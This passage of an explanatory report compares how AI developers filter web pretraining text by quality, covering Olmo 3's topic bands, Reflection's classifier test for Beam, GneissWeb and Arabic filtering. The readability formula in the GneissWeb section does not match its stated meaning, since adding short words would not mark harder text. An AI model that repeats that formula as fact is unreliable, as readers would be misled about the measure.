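The Allen Institute for AI has moved towards weighting web pages by quality. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes experiments with FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers for the late stage of training, when the model sees a smaller amount of better text. The DCLM cutoff kept about 66% of the web text. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute sorted web pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands using a classifier similar to DCLM's. It used tiny trial models to set each topic's share, much as Wettig and colleagues had, and repeated the better pages within a topic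 more often. A hobby page is thus ranked against other hobby pages, as it would be with a separate cutoff for each domain. The institute still uses educational scores for specialised material, including mathematics pages that score at least 3 on a separate scale and a collection of educational code.

Reflection, the company behind the 501-billion-parameter model Beam, tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier and decided to train its own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on a small set of deliberately difficult pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 52% of the time, little better than chance. DCLM's classifier did so 65% of the time and Reflection's own 91%. The result fits the concern that an educational score penalises some subjects even when the writing is good, but the report does not break down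 the errors by subject. Reflection also chose the pages and decided which were good.

None of these developers appears to have reported how their filters affect social groups. The dialect tests by Hawasly and colleagues come closest, but they measure a model's abilities rather than whose text the corpus contains. Olmo 3's developers published the topic labels, the quality classifier and the data, so outsiders could check how its filtering affects social groups.

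### The cost in text and benchmark scores

No single experiment compares all these approaches. The table lists gains over less heavily filtered text. Because the models and tests differ, only large differences between rows are meaningful. The first two rows come from Wettig and colleagues' experiments.

| Approach | Text kept | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff on FineWeb-Edu's score | 15% | 2.6 points |
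| Same score, with a budget for each topic and format | 15% | 4.6 points |
| Several quality signals (*GneissWeb*) | 67% | 2.7 points |
| Arabic educational score of 2 or more | About 83% of pages | 2.4 and 3.2 points, on two test suites |

*GneissWeb* is the clearest sign that a developer can keep most of the text and still improve a model. Its researchers, at IBM, reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 10 trillion using several measures. One is a readability score:

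(words + words of three letters or fewer) ÷ sentences

A higher score means harder text. Science and medical pages tend to score high, so the researchers set the limit separately for different categories. They also used DCLM's classifier and one of their own, for which 95% of the examples of good text were textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model. Filtering that keeps two thirds of the tokens could therefore still remove most of the text in a dialect or style that differs from a chatbot's prose.

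Short training runs also make a strict filter look better than it is, because the model never runs out of new pages. Reflection's developers therefore reduced the text available to their small test models in proportion to the length of each run, so that the models would repeat text as much as in the final run. The smallest test models did best with the top 15% of the web text, and the largest with the top 30%. The developers kept 45% for Beam itself, but earlier rules had already removed about two thirds of the deduplicated English text, so only about 14% of that text remained.

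Milder filtering also seems to work better for languages with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that keeping 56% of Arabic text gave better results than keeping 10% or 20% with every classifier tested.
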